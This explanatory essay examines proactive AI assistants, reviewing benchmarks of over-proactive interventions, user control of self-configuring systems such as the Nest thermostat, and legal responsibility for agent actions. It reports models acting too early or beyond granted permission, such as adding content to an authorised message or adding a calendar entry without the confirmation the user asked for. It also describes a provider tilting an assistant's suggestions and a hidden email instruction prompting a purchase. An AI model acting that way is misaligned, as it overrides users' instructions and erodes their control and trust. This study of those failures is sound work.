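Pei and colleagues tested ten language models in the simulated lives of 50 people, each with email, a calendar, chat, contacts, a wallet, a database and files. The 400 scenarios involve four kinds of need: something missing that a future activity requires, a stalled activity, a possible harm, and an optional benefit. A model sees the events up to some point in a scenario and can look for more information. It then either does nothing or makes one intervention, which can be a reminder, a preparation or an action with outside effects.

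Twenty annotators judged whether each of 8,000 responses was acceptable and, if not, what was wrong with it. They counted doing nothing as acceptable when that was the right choice. In the table, "too early" and "too far" are percentages of all of a model's responses, and one response can be both.

| Model | Did nothing | Too early | Too far | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
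| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.6% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.4% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.6% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

Even the best model gave an acceptable response only 72.88 percent of the time. The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, of which 2,188 (61.20 percent) were over-proactive, meaning they came too early or went too far. Early interventions were almost three times as common as late ones, and excessive help was about twice as common as insufficient help.

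The two best models did nothing in about 30 percent of cases, usually after a search. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 241 cases, and annotators accepted that choice in 182 of them. In those 182 cases it had run almost 17 commands on average, slightly more than before its accepted interventions. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened much more often at the same points in the same scenarios. This raised its acceptability by 5.9 points through good interventions but lowered it by 20.7 points through interventions in cases where it should have done nothing.

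Restraint alone does not make a good assistant. Qwen 3.5 9B did nothing in a fifth of cases, but it was acceptable in only 41.5 percent. Pei and colleagues found that the larger Qwen 3.8 27B intervened more often at the same moments and scored 14.4 points higher.

Looking up the facts first seems to help. Annotators accepted 59.0 percent of reminders from models that had read something relevant in the database or files, compared with 40.8 percent from models that had not. The gap shrinks to about 9 points after adjusting for differences between models and situations, and other differences between the responses could explain some of what remains.

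But a model can have the relevant facts and still fail to respect them. In one scenario, a stored authorisation allowed the assistant to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Two models found this restriction. Qwen 3.8 27B sent exactly those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a place and a request about Saturday morning, and the annotator judged that it had gone too far. Claude was right that someone needed a message, so a better estimate of p would not have stopped it from exceeding the permission it had just read.

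Part of the 61 percent may reflect the design of the test. Pei and colleagues sampled every stage of a scenario about equally often, so if the right moment usually comes late, models have more chances to be early than late. They do not claim that the same proportions would hold in everyday life. The finding about excessive help is harder to attribute to the choice of moments. Only one annotator judged each response, and the annotators had broadly similar backgrounds, although help that one person finds intrusive may be welcome to another. Because the same annotator judged all the models on a given scenario, the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute scores.

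### What an overstep does to trust

HALO resets the scenario before each response, so a bad intervention has no effect on later ones. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym to measure such effects. It has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days. Each scenario has three simulated users, who prefer different intervention depths for different tasks. They tested 23 configurations, combining nine language models with up to three harnesses, including OpenClaw. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions.

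Claude Opus 5 did best overall, but it matched the user's preferred intervention depth in only 52.4 percent of cases. The other models ranged from 39 to 51 percent. Random choice among the three depths would match about a third of the time, so the models' choices reflected what users wanted, but only weakly. The models also did poorly on timing. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7 percent on doing urgent work first and deferring work that would compete with it, and every other model scored below 20 percent.

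Better task performance did little to solve either problem. Models that did more useful work were only slightly more likely to choose the right depth (correlation 0.34). Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from none to its highest setting improved its task score from 50.0 to 58.9, but its trust scores levelled off. Changing the harness had mixed effects. Moving Claude Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw improved its timing by 21.1 points but lowered its match with preferred depth by 3.8.

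The language models that graded the runs were poor at detecting this kind of failure. They rated Claude Opus 5 at 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.72 for understandability, even though it chose the wrong depth almost half the time. Their trust ratings correlated much more strongly with how well an agent did the work than with whether it stayed within the user's wishes. A developer who relies on such ratings could therefore unknowingly train an assistant to overstep.

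People reacted much more strongly. Oh and colleagues had 30 participants read 14 scenarios. Four were logs of a week with an assistant, and participants rated their trust on a five-point scale at three points in the week. In one scenario, the user of a language-learning app tells the assistant to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The assistant asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking. The slot is free and the session is correct.

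Mean trust fell by 1.86 points after a misaligned action and rose by 1.27 when the assistant returned to aligned behaviour. When an assistant behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust fell from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, although participants rated the final action as highly appropriate.

The act, ask or wait rule leaves out this loss if its utilities cover only the immediate result. Suppose that after one unwanted calendar entry, the owner makes the assistant ask about the next ten, all of which she would have wanted. Each question lowers her utility by 0.2, or 2 in total, so the unwanted entry has a utility of −2 instead of 0. The threshold for acting then rises from 0.78 to 0.93.

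The study is better evidence that people object to correct actions taken without permission than of how much their trust falls. All 30 participants were familiar with language models, and they were reading about someone else's assistant, with nothing of their own at stake. In the language-class scenario, the user had also told the assistant twice to ask first, so trust presumably fell because the assistant disobeyed an instruction. It might fall less when an assistant only misjudges an unstated preference.

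The participants also had strong views about timing. Only 26.7 percent would accept correct help that competed with work in progress, whereas 97.8 percent would accept help prepared overnight, even if it needed correcting in the morning. Even when immediate help would take just ten minutes to review and would not delay anything, 64.4 percent preferred to have it overnight. These results support the way Pulse scheduled its research and suggest that many offers of help fail because of when they arrive. Proactive work can often go ahead while the user is away, provided that it is limited to preparation.

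### Permission before every action

The simplest way to keep an assistant from overstepping is to make it unable to act without permission. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PARE, a simulated phone on which an assistant works this way alongside a simulated user. The assistant starts in a mode where it can watch the user's actions and read information from any app, but can't change anything. It can only wait or send the user a proposal. If the user accepts, the assistant switches to a second mode, with full access to the apps, to carry out the task. If the user refuses, it goes back to observing.

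Of the options in the rule, PARE allows waiting and asking but never acting directly. With the utilities in the first table, this restriction lowers utility by 0.2 each time the user would have wanted the action anyway. That loss is small when an unwanted action is worth −5, but rather large for routine calendar entries. The restriction doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because the model can't use the tools for changing things until the user has agreed.

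Nathani and colleagues tested seven models on 143 tasks, using GPT-5-mini to simulate the user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made proposals in 12.8 percent of its turns, and the simulated user accepted 78.2 percent of them. GPT-5 made proposals in 28.1 percent of its turns, with 70.2 percent accepted. The best models, which newer ones have since replaced, completed about 42 percent of the tasks.

A detailed breakdown of the simulated user's responses points to poor timing by GPT-5, although the researchers suggest that it was overconfident about what the user wanted. The user rejected 7.4 percent of GPT-5's proposals outright, slightly less than for Claude, but put off 23.4 percent to look for more information first. For example, a proposal to schedule a meeting might arrive when the user had seen only the first line of the email about it. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, made 74.7 percent of its proposals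 before the user knew enough to decide. These figures don't measure calibration directly, because that would require each model to state a probability before every proposal.

Asking permission therefore doesn't prevent an assistant from interrupting too early. Much of the over-proactivity in HALO would also have remained if the assistant had asked permission. Only about 1,290 of the 8,000 responses in HALO were actions with outside effects. Even if all of those were over-proactive, at least about 900 of the 2,188 over-proactive responses were reminders or preparations.

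PARE's simulated user was also probably stricter than a real one. Nathani and colleagues instructed it to reject vague proposals, and it didn't get tired or distracted. In Yan's permissions experiment, people who had to approve every action let through 40 percent of the unrequested ones. Permission also doesn't cover everything that follows. Once the user in PARE agrees to a proposal, the assistant works out the steps by itself, with access to every app, and reports back only when it has finished or decided that the task is impossible. A user who agreed to "send the message about the kitchen" would not have seen the extra name, place and request before the message went out.

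## What users lose when a system configures itself

User control is easier to examine as five abilities: setting a system's goal, foreseeing its actions, understanding them, stopping them and undoing them. A system that configures itself can remove one of these and leave another intact. For example, a user who lets an assistant send a message may decide whether it goes out, but not what it contains.

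### Five abilities and three systems

Phones and laptops that update themselves often let the owner postpone an update for a few days. Undoing an update may be much harder, because the new version may have converted her files to a format that the old one can't read. The vendor also decides what goes into the update, and may combine a security fix that she wants with a redesigned menu that she doesn't.

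A learning thermostat builds a heating schedule from the adjustments people make. Anyone can turn the dial and change the temperature at once, but the household may not foresee that turning it down tonight will also make the house colder next Tuesday.

Administrators of a self-tuning database such as IBM's DB2 keep more of the five abilities because they can limit or override its adjustments. But they can't easily predict how much memory each use will get at a given time, because that depends on the workload, and they can understand a change afterwards only if the software recorded the estimates behind it.

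| Ability | Automatic updates | Learning thermostat | Self-tuning database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | The vendor sets it | Only indirectly, through adjustments | Mostly |
| Foresee | The date, but not every effect | Poorly | The limits, but not each change |
| Understand | From the release notes | Poorly | If the software keeps a record |
| Stop | Often only for a while | Easily | Easily |
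| Undo | Often with difficulty | The temperature easily, the learned schedule less so | Easily, apart from any time lost |

The table describes common designs, and individual products differ. Losing an ability doesn't always matter. For example, few administrators want to predict every change in a database's memory. A vendor may also have a good reason to limit an ability. If owners could refuse security updates forever, attackers might use their outdated machines against other people.

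### The case for delegating the details

Supporters of moving people above the loop can defend it as a way of keeping control, not giving it up. Their argument has four steps:

1. People have too little attention to decide every detail.
2. If machines handle the details, people can spend their attention on higher-level decisions.
3. Those higher-level decisions settle the details.
4. So people who delegate the details still control them.

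The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is sometimes true. In the example of the ten servers, weights of 9 and 3 produce exactly one best split, and an administrator can change that split by changing the weights. Apart from the risk that the goal contains errors, she loses very little by not assigning each server herself.

Many goals can be met in more than one way. Twenty hotels might fit the request "Book me a decent hotel near the conference," and the request doesn't determine which one the assistant books. The user controls the outcome only if she doesn't care which of the twenty she gets, or if the assistant chooses as she would have.

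The third step also assumes that the person states a goal and the machine works out the details. A learning thermostat instead infers a policy from people's low-level adjustments. Its users haven't moved up to higher-level decisions, because the software makes those for them.

### People gave up some control and liked the result

In *Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control away from the User?*, Barkhuus and Dey (2003) compared how people felt about three levels of interactivity. With personalisation, for example, a phone's owner sets how it behaves in meetings. With passive context-awareness, the phone detects a meeting and notifies her, and she decides whether to silence it. With active context-awareness, the phone detects the meeting and silences itself.

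Participants in Barkhuus and Dey's study felt less in control of the context-aware applications than of those they personalised, but preferred the context-aware ones anyway. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will accept a lot of autonomy in an application if its usefulness outweighs their limited control over it. Nova (2007), in *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*, quotes their warning that people who liked an active service at first might become frustrated by the lack of control and turn it off.

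Participants thought the exchange worthwhile, which supports the first half of the delegation argument. But they also felt they had less control, so the result doesn't support the conclusion that delegating the details leaves their control intact.

The experiment has two limits. Barkhuus describes the technology in her thesis as "pre-prototype", so participants were judging something they had not lived with, and the warning that they might turn it off was a prediction. The experiment also measured how much control people felt they had, which can differ from how much they actually had. In Yan's experiment with permissions, people felt highly in control under every arrangement but approved many actions nobody had requested.

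### Nineteen homes with a learning thermostat

The Nest, released in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It took about a week to build a schedule from people's adjustments and then kept revising it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, it switched to an "away" temperature. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed one for *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013). Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

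Most participants were satisfied with the Nest, largely because they could finally work their thermostat. One woman had found her old one so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of changing the temperature. With the Nest, she could check and adjust the temperature from her phone. The more automated device gave her more control, but because of its display and phone app rather than its learning.

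Nine participants said that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them had regular routines. Eight said that the learning worked badly. One man had turned the temperature down for his visiting pregnant daughter, and the thermostat treated this as a new daily preference. He told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it." He could still turn the dial whenever he liked, but he had no way to adjust the temperature without also changing what the thermostat would do on later days.

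Participants also struggled to understand the device, which made it harder for them to correct. One man was working at home when the Nest registered the house as empty and let it warm to about 80°F. He switched off the away feature but wasn't sure this had solved the problem, so he walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He left the feature off anyway, because he didn't trust it to work.

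Another man deleted the temporary changes that his Nest thermostat had saved, and the thermostat then stopped learning from him. He never found out why and thought it was probably his fault. He couldn't foresee what else deleting an entry would affect, even though it ought to be the simplest kind of undo.

What people got in return is also unclear. Many participants had expected to save energy but couldn't tell whether they had, and in four of the ten diary households the away feature failed to come on when everyone was out. Some of the clearest savings came from people acting on information. One man noticed in the energy history that his air conditioner ran for ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, and it then ran for six or seven. But most participants paid less attention to the schedule and the energy history once the novelty had worn off.

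The households in the study were unusual. Eighteen of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat were men, many of them worked in software, and they had paid $249 when an ordinary thermostat cost $30 to $40. If they couldn't work out what the thermostat was learning, less technical households probably couldn't either. But the study can't show how common these problems were among all owners, and it covers only the first version of the product.

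The "user" of a system that configures itself may be several people with different wishes. One study participant programmed his Nest thermostat's schedule by hand because he didn't want it to learn from his family, who in his view set the temperature too high or too low. This gave him more control over the thermostat's goal and presumably left them with less.

### How administrators keep control of their systems

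Unlike householders, administrators control the system as their job. *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (Barrett, Maglio and colleagues, 2004) reports fieldwork by IBM researchers who watched database and web administrators at large service centres in the United States. Each visit lasted three to five days, and two researchers usually followed one administrator a day, one taking notes and the other filming. They watched 12 administrators over 25 days and recorded nearly 200 hours of video.

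Administrators spent much of their time making sure they could predict what a change would do. They might prepare for a week to run a handful of commands, rehearsing them on test machines and then on exact copies of the live system. In one final rehearsal, an administrator called Christine accidentally deleted a semicolon from a script. The script failed partway through, and she and a colleague then spent a long time trying to delete a faulty table that didn't exist. It took over an hour to return the system to its starting point. Because this was a rehearsal, the error never reached the customers' database.

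Many of the administrators automated some of their own work by writing scripts that checked their servers and sent an alert if something was wrong. But they often distrusted graphical tools. One considered these tools less truthful than typed commands because they were slower to show the system's current state. An administrator can read a script she wrote, predict what it will do and stop it. This suggests that administrators mainly dislike automation they can't inspect, rather than automation itself.

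The fieldwork weakens two steps of the delegation argument. The second step is that delegation frees attention for more important decisions. Barrett and colleagues cite earlier research which found that automation reduces workload in normal conditions but increases it in a crisis, so it frees attention mostly when people need it least. The third step is weaker because a missing semicolon or a misconfigured firewall can defeat a sound high-level decision, so administrators sometimes need to examine the details at any depth.

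Like Kephart and Chess, Barrett and colleagues expected high-level policies to make mistakes more dangerous. They also foresaw a new kind of error, in which the administrator and the computer interpret the same instruction differently. These were forecasts, because the administrators they studied ran conventional systems. Their fieldwork is good evidence of what administrators do to stay in control, but not of how self-management changes their work.

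### What a system should tell its users

The administrators needed to know what any automated system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Bellotti and Edwards, in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, had made similar demands in 2001 for context-aware systems, which adjust to what they sense about people and places. They argued that software can't reliably infer what people want. A sensor's temperature reading, for example, doesn't show whether a room is too hot for someone who has just come back from a run.

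They called their main requirement intelligibility. A system that acts on what it infers must be able to show its users what information it has, how it got it and what it is doing in response. An ordinary thermostat does some of this by displaying its target temperature. If the display reads 70°F and the room is sweltering, the owner can tell that the cooling has failed. If the thermostat were hidden or had no display, it might work just as well, but she would find it much harder to use.

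Accountability, their other requirement, concerns systems that connect people with one another. If a system shares someone's notes with others at a meeting, she should be able to find out who has read them. To achieve both, Bellotti and Edwards set out four principles:

- Tell users what the system can do and how it currently interprets the situation.
- Show them what will happen if they do something, what is happening now, and what they have done.
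- Disclose who is acting and what they are doing, particularly when private information is involved.
- Give users control over actions that affect them, especially where interests conflict.

Common software designs can make these principles hard to follow. Designers often separate the component that interprets sensor readings from the application that acts on the result. The application then receives only a conclusion, such as "nobody is home". It can't show that this conclusion rests on two hours without movement in one hallway, which is what the man who kept walking past his thermostat needed to know.

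Bellotti and Edwards defined effective control by how easily users get the outcome they want, and did not want people to have to approve everything. They argued that if there is only slight doubt about what the user wants, the system can act but must make correction easy. If there is significant doubt, it should propose the action and wait for confirmation. If it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. They wrote that Microsoft Word's automatic corrections were usually right but infuriated people because it was so hard to stop them or reverse the wrong ones.

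This rule is simpler than Horvitz's calculation, but it leaves out the possible harm. Bellotti and Edwards were also too pessimistic in predicting that systems relying heavily on machine interpretation were "destined to fail". The Nest interpreted behaviour crudely, but about half the participants who expressed a view thought it did this well enough. Systems still need to be intelligible, because even one that usually guesses correctly has to give people a way to notice when it hasn't.

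### Proactive people

Better explanations still leave the machine in charge of the action. To change that, Rogers (2006), in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, proposed moving from proactive computing to "proactive people", with technology that involves people more actively in what they do instead of doing things for them.

Rogers argued partly that anticipation didn't work because people's motives and routines vary too much. She thought it difficult, if not impossible, to predict from context what someone needs at a given moment. BlueEyes, an IBM project to build computers that could "see" and "feel", produced a television that switched itself on when somebody looked at it. Rogers pointed out that this would annoy someone who looked up from a book and stared into space.

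Rogers's other objection would apply even if prediction worked perfectly. She asked whether people who relied on their surroundings to plan, remember and decide for them would get worse at doing these things themselves. Bainbridge had made a similar point about operators who lose practice, but operators need their skills mainly when the automation fails, whereas Rogers valued thinking and learning for their own sake.

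Her alternatives were designed for particular activities and places. In the Ambient Wood project, children explored a woodland with devices that played the sounds of biological processes or recorded what the children found. WaterBot, a system fitted to a household tap, chimed when somebody turned the water off and displayed the household's water use. A device that closed the tap automatically might save as much water, but users wouldn't learn anything from it.

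Rogers reports that evaluations of the learning projects found that participants understood more and felt strongly engaged. She also acknowledges that many of these projects took a lot of technology, money and researchers' time, and that no long-term study had yet convincingly shown that such feedback changes people's habits. The Nest users who stopped looking at their energy history are a reason to doubt that it does.

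Want and colleagues had already given the main reply, that people have too little attention for so many devices. Someone with a thousand devices that each needed one minute of attention a week would spend almost 17 hours a week on them. No design can make a thousand devices engaging, and most people don't want a device like a smoke alarm to be engaging.

The reply is convincing for devices that nobody would miss managing, but it doesn't show that machines should take over everything they can. A person might happily let a machine configure her router and still want to plan her own holiday. Rogers's claim about prediction is less convincing today than her claim about what is worth doing. The best language models in HALO were far from reliable, but they did much better than a television that responds to a glance.

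Designers also choose the goals of engaging technology. WaterBot's designers wanted people to use less water, and Rogers writes approvingly of devices that persuade by gentle "nagging". Keeping people active therefore doesn't guarantee that they are pursuing their own aims.

### Whose interests the suggestion serves

An assistant that suggests a hotel has access to its user's budget, her calendar and perhaps a record of where she has enjoyed staying. If twenty hotels meet her request, whoever influences the choice among them can benefit while still giving her what she asked for. That might be the company that runs the assistant, a business that pays that company, or an outside provider that has found a way to affect the assistant's suggestions.

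In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues found that an outside provider could tilt a proactive assistant's suggestions towards its own offering while the assistant otherwise worked normally. The provider didn't need to see the user's private information, because the assistant already had it and used it to explain why the offering suited her. The suggestions could stay relevant and accurate, and the user still made the final choice, but the tilt led users to choose the favoured option more often. These users were all simulated, so the study can't show how strongly real people would respond.

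The user in such a case seems to have kept most of her control. She set the goal, saw the suggestion before anything happened, and could refuse it or cancel the booking later. But she doesn't understand why this hotel came first. An explanation such as "it is close to your meeting" might not help, because it could be true of six other hotels too.

She is also unlikely to detect the influence from any single suggestion. Suppose the favoured option is worth $5 less to her than the best one each time. She would have no reason to reject it, but over 200 suggestions she would lose $1,000. To notice, she would have to compare many suggestions with the alternatives the assistant passed over.

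This is the delegation argument's weakest point. Somebody or something else decides whatever a person's instruction leaves open, and the more she delegates, the more there is to decide. Participants at a workshop described by Kaur and colleagues wanted users to be able to ask why a suggestion came when it did, why the system chose it, what data it used and what the alternatives were. Seeing the alternatives would help most against a biased choice, unless the provider has also shaped the list. Users would also need to know who gains if they accept the suggestion.

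### Giving control back

A preview gives users back some of their ability to foresee what a system will do. Administrators already preview changes by rehearsing them, and Barrett and colleagues wanted autonomic systems to make it easy to build test copies and check the results. Christine's semicolon is one case in which a rehearsal caught an error. A thermostat could show a one-line preview when someone turns the dial: "75°F tonight and every weekday evening." Someone who changed the temperature only for a visitor would see the mistake before it became a schedule.

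Yang and Newman proposed something similar. Their "incidental intelligibility" would give people small explanations during things they were already doing, because few householders will study a thermostat for its own sake. They also suggested letting people flag an adjustment as an exception, so that the software would not learn from it. A "just tonight" button would have solved the problem of the pregnant daughter. They tested neither idea, and they expected flags to be difficult because people don't always know at the time that they are doing something unusual.

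Undoing a command that reorganises a large amount of data can be impractical, so Barrett and colleagues wanted systems to warn people before any step they couldn't undo. A household thermostat would need two kinds of undo, one for the temperature and one for what the software has learned from it.

Adjustable autonomy lets people choose how much the system does by itself. Barrett and colleagues, like Kephart and Chess, wanted new automation to begin with recommendations. Nest owners had a cruder choice, since they could only turn the thermostat's learning or its away feature on or off. The man who switched off the away feature stopped the unwanted warming but also lost the savings. A middle setting, in which the thermostat messaged his phone before changing the temperature, might have avoided both problems, though it would have interrupted him occasionally.

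Evidence on how well these designs work is thin. Koehler, Ziebart and colleagues (2013) gave ten people feedback on their energy use and remote control of their heating for three months. Participants liked the remote control and, by the researchers' measure, managed their heating with 78.8 percent accuracy, an improvement of 6.3 percent. This modest gain in a small group came from better manual control, not from giving people more say over an automatic system. Yan's experiment gives reason for caution about settings in particular, because the people who wrote their own standing rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

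Most of the field evidence also comes from thermostats and servers of the 2000s and early 2010s, which did far less than an assistant with access to someone's email and bank account. In 2026, Kaur and colleagues still listed long-term studies of proactive systems in everyday use as future work. Such studies matter because users' opinions can change over time. In the Nest study, the man who felt he had lost control had told the researchers six months earlier that the thermostat worked well and seemed to understand what he found comfortable.

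## Who answers for what the machine did

The founders of both programmes saw that machines acting by themselves would raise legal questions, but left those questions to others. Tennenhouse set aside accountability "when computers are authorized to make decisions on our behalf" and the invasiveness of having sensors everywhere, though he wanted proactive systems to keep records, partly for legal purposes. Kephart and Chess called on the legal profession for help.

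Tennenhouse's word "authorized" implies that somebody has given permission. A machine that acts before being asked may do something nobody permitted, and it can then be unclear who is responsible.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose a woman lets an assistant read her email and calendar, and gives it a payment card so it can order groceries. The assistant finds an email about a camping trip, finds no sign that she owns a tent, and buys one for $240. She had already arranged by phone to borrow her brother's.

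People can be responsible for this purchase in four senses. The first is causing it. The owner, the company that runs the assistant, the developer of its language model and the friend who sent the email all contributed. The purchase might not have happened without each of them, so causation rarely settles who should pay.

Authorising is narrower, since the owner gave permission to buy groceries, not a tent. But the shop received an ordinary order with a valid card and could not see her instructions. Under the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another, an employer who lets a buyer appear to have full authority may have to honour a purchase that the buyer had secret orders not to make. These rules don't apply directly to a program, because it is not a legal person, but the shop is in the same position as the seller who dealt with that buyer.

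Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or accept a penalty, and it can fall on a person who neither authorised the act nor did anything wrong. Employers, for example, usually pay for harm their staff cause in the course of their work. One justification is that an employer can take precautions and buy insurance more easily than a passer-by.

Finally, the company that runs the assistant may be able to explain what happened, since it can probably find out which email led to the purchase and which tools the assistant used. The owner has to argue with the shop or her bank, but she may not have the records.

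Who should bear the loss depends on small details of the story. The last column gives a plausible judgement about what is fair, before considering any particular law.

| Change to the story | Did the owner authorise the purchase? | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| She had told the assistant to buy anything her trips required, up to $300 | Yes | The owner |
| She had told it to ask before buying anything except groceries | No | The company that runs the assistant |
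| The shop had hidden an instruction to buy the tent in an advertising email | No | The shop, and perhaps the company |
| She saw the order, kept the tent and took it camping | Not at first, but she accepted it later | The owner |

The assistant did the same thing in all four cases. If it had only suggested the tent, which is a lower intervention depth, the question of authority would hardly have come up.

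### Whether a machine can be blamed

Criminal law usually also requires that the wrongdoer deserve blame. In *Law, human agency and autonomic computing*, Hildebrandt and Rouvroy (2011) brought together philosophers of technology and of law to consider how self-governing systems affect ideas that legal systems depend on, such as intention and personhood. They suggested that as artificial systems need less deliberate human intervention, these ideas may become too fragile to distinguish people from machines.

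Mireille Hildebrandt's own chapter takes up a challenge that runs roughly as follows:

1. Unconscious processes produce most human behaviour.
2. If people have no access to the causes of their behaviour, the reasons they give for it may be a comfortable illusion.
3. In that case, people do not clearly differ from autonomic computing systems.
4. So either courts can hold such systems criminally liable, or it makes no sense to hold people liable.

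Hildebrandt (2011), in *Autonomic and autonomous ‘thinking’*, rejects this conclusion, though she does not deny that much of our thinking is unconscious. She argues that autonomous action comes from the interplay between unconscious and conscious thought, and that this interplay makes it possible to blame someone. An experienced driver, for example, brakes without deliberating, but he can also reflect on how he drives, notice that he follows other cars too closely, and change the habit. We can blame him for a crash partly because he could have changed it.

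This reply easily excludes a thermostat or a self-tuning database. It is less decisive for a language-model agent, which can write out reasons before it acts and revise its plan when someone objects. The reasons it writes may not be what produced its action, but on the second premise the same is true of people. Excluding the agent would require showing that human reflection is different in kind, and philosophers of mind disagree about whether it is.

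The answer makes little difference in the case of the tent. Convicting the assistant would not return the $240, and it would give the company no reason to set better limits unless the conviction also hurt the company. Blaming the machine could even help its builders avoid blame.

Hildebrandt also warned that autonomic environments might influence people's unconscious behaviour without their knowing why they act as they do. If that happened often enough, people's own responsibility would be in doubt as well as the machine's. She left this problem for later work.

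Antoinette Rouvroy's chapter treats this as a political problem, which she describes as government by prediction. People can disobey an ordinary law and then defend themselves in court. An authority that predicts behaviour from data can instead change people's surroundings in advance, for example by closing a station to those it expects to cause trouble. It doesn't need their obedience, and the people it turns away have done nothing that a court could judge. The objection is strongest when people cannot discover or dispute the prediction, and much weaker when the system shows them what it has inferred and lets them overrule it.

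Roger Brownsword starts from the person who delegates. He wants to settle what autonomy and responsibility mean before asking how technology affects them, and he defends a "community of rights". On this view, the tent's owner answers for the purchase only to the extent that handing over the decision was her own informed choice. That seems right but is hard to apply. She chose to connect her email and her card, but she may not have understood that the assistant could charge the card because of something in her email.

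Jos de Mul and Bibi van den Berg respond to worries about lost autonomy by arguing that human action has always been "remote controlled" to some degree by customs, institutions and tools. They argue that if this influence is compatible with acting freely, influence from computers need not be a special threat.

The argument refutes the view that a free action must have no outside influences, but it doesn't show that all outside influences are equally acceptable. The law treats a persuasive advertisement differently from a fraudulent one, although both affect what a customer buys. Customs also have no owner who profits each time somebody follows them, whereas a company that can bias an assistant's suggestions profits when people follow those suggestions.

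Other contributors doubted that there was much to debate. In his 2012 review of *Law, Human Agency, and Autonomic Computing*, edited by Mireille Hildebrandt and Antoinette Rouvroy, Coeckelbergh reports that Don Ihde thought autonomic computing was still a fantasy, and that Jannis Kallinikos thought data processing could just as well increase people's capacity to act. Coeckelbergh noted that low technology raises many of the same problems. The book's opening example is the urinals of Amsterdam, where a picture of a fly influences how men aim. He also found that the book says more about agency than about law.

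Ihde's objection is less convincing now that agents buy things and repair servers. Coeckelbergh's is harder to dismiss because a picture of a fly does influence people without their consent, although the picture can't enter into a contract.

### Contracts that no person has read

In the United States, the main rule on contracts made by software is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Under the Act, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program used independently to "initiate an action" or respond to records without an individual's review, so it covers systems that act without being asked.

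The tent's owner therefore can't escape the contract just because she never saw the order. Section 14 removes only that objection. It doesn't establish that she is bound, and it leaves the contract's terms to ordinary contract law. Under the official comments, the program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. The comments also leave courts to adapt the definition for future programs that may act autonomously rather than just automatically.

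Under the Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction, for example if she typed 10 when she wanted 1 and the website gave her no chance to correct it. The Act has no matching rule for an individual whose own agent makes the error.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in 2024, also covers systems that act without a person's review. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

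An order for one tent would probably fail the second condition, because the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the assistant had ordered 240 tents for delivery to a small flat, the shop should have suspected one, and the owner would have a good argument. The rule therefore protects owners more against absurd actions than against plausible ones they did not want. An assistant that has good information about its owner will mostly make plausible mistakes.

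The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. It also covers only the two parties to the contract, so it doesn't determine whether the owner can recover her money from the company that runs the assistant. That depends on the company's terms of service and on consumer law. In the European Union, a much older rule may help her more than any rule about automation. It lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days without giving a reason, so she could return the tent and nobody would have to decide who authorised the purchase.

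### Decisions, supervisors and defects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on her or affects her to a similarly significant degree. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with her, when a law authorises them, or when she has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, she can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

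Article 22 of the GDPR applies whether or not anyone requested the decision. It covers, for example, an insurer's system that predicts a customer will become a bad risk and cancels her policy. According to the EU's privacy regulators, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each decision without considering it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if lenders rely heavily on it.

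The tent purchase is a much weaker case for applying Article 22. It has a legal effect because it creates a contract, but the article was designed for organisations that decide about people, and here the assistant acted in its owner's name. Many small actions also fall below the article's threshold individually, even if a thousand of them together would change someone's life considerably.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is closer to supervision from above the loop. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret and override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, though Bainbridge would have doubted that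 awareness is enough.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as machinery.

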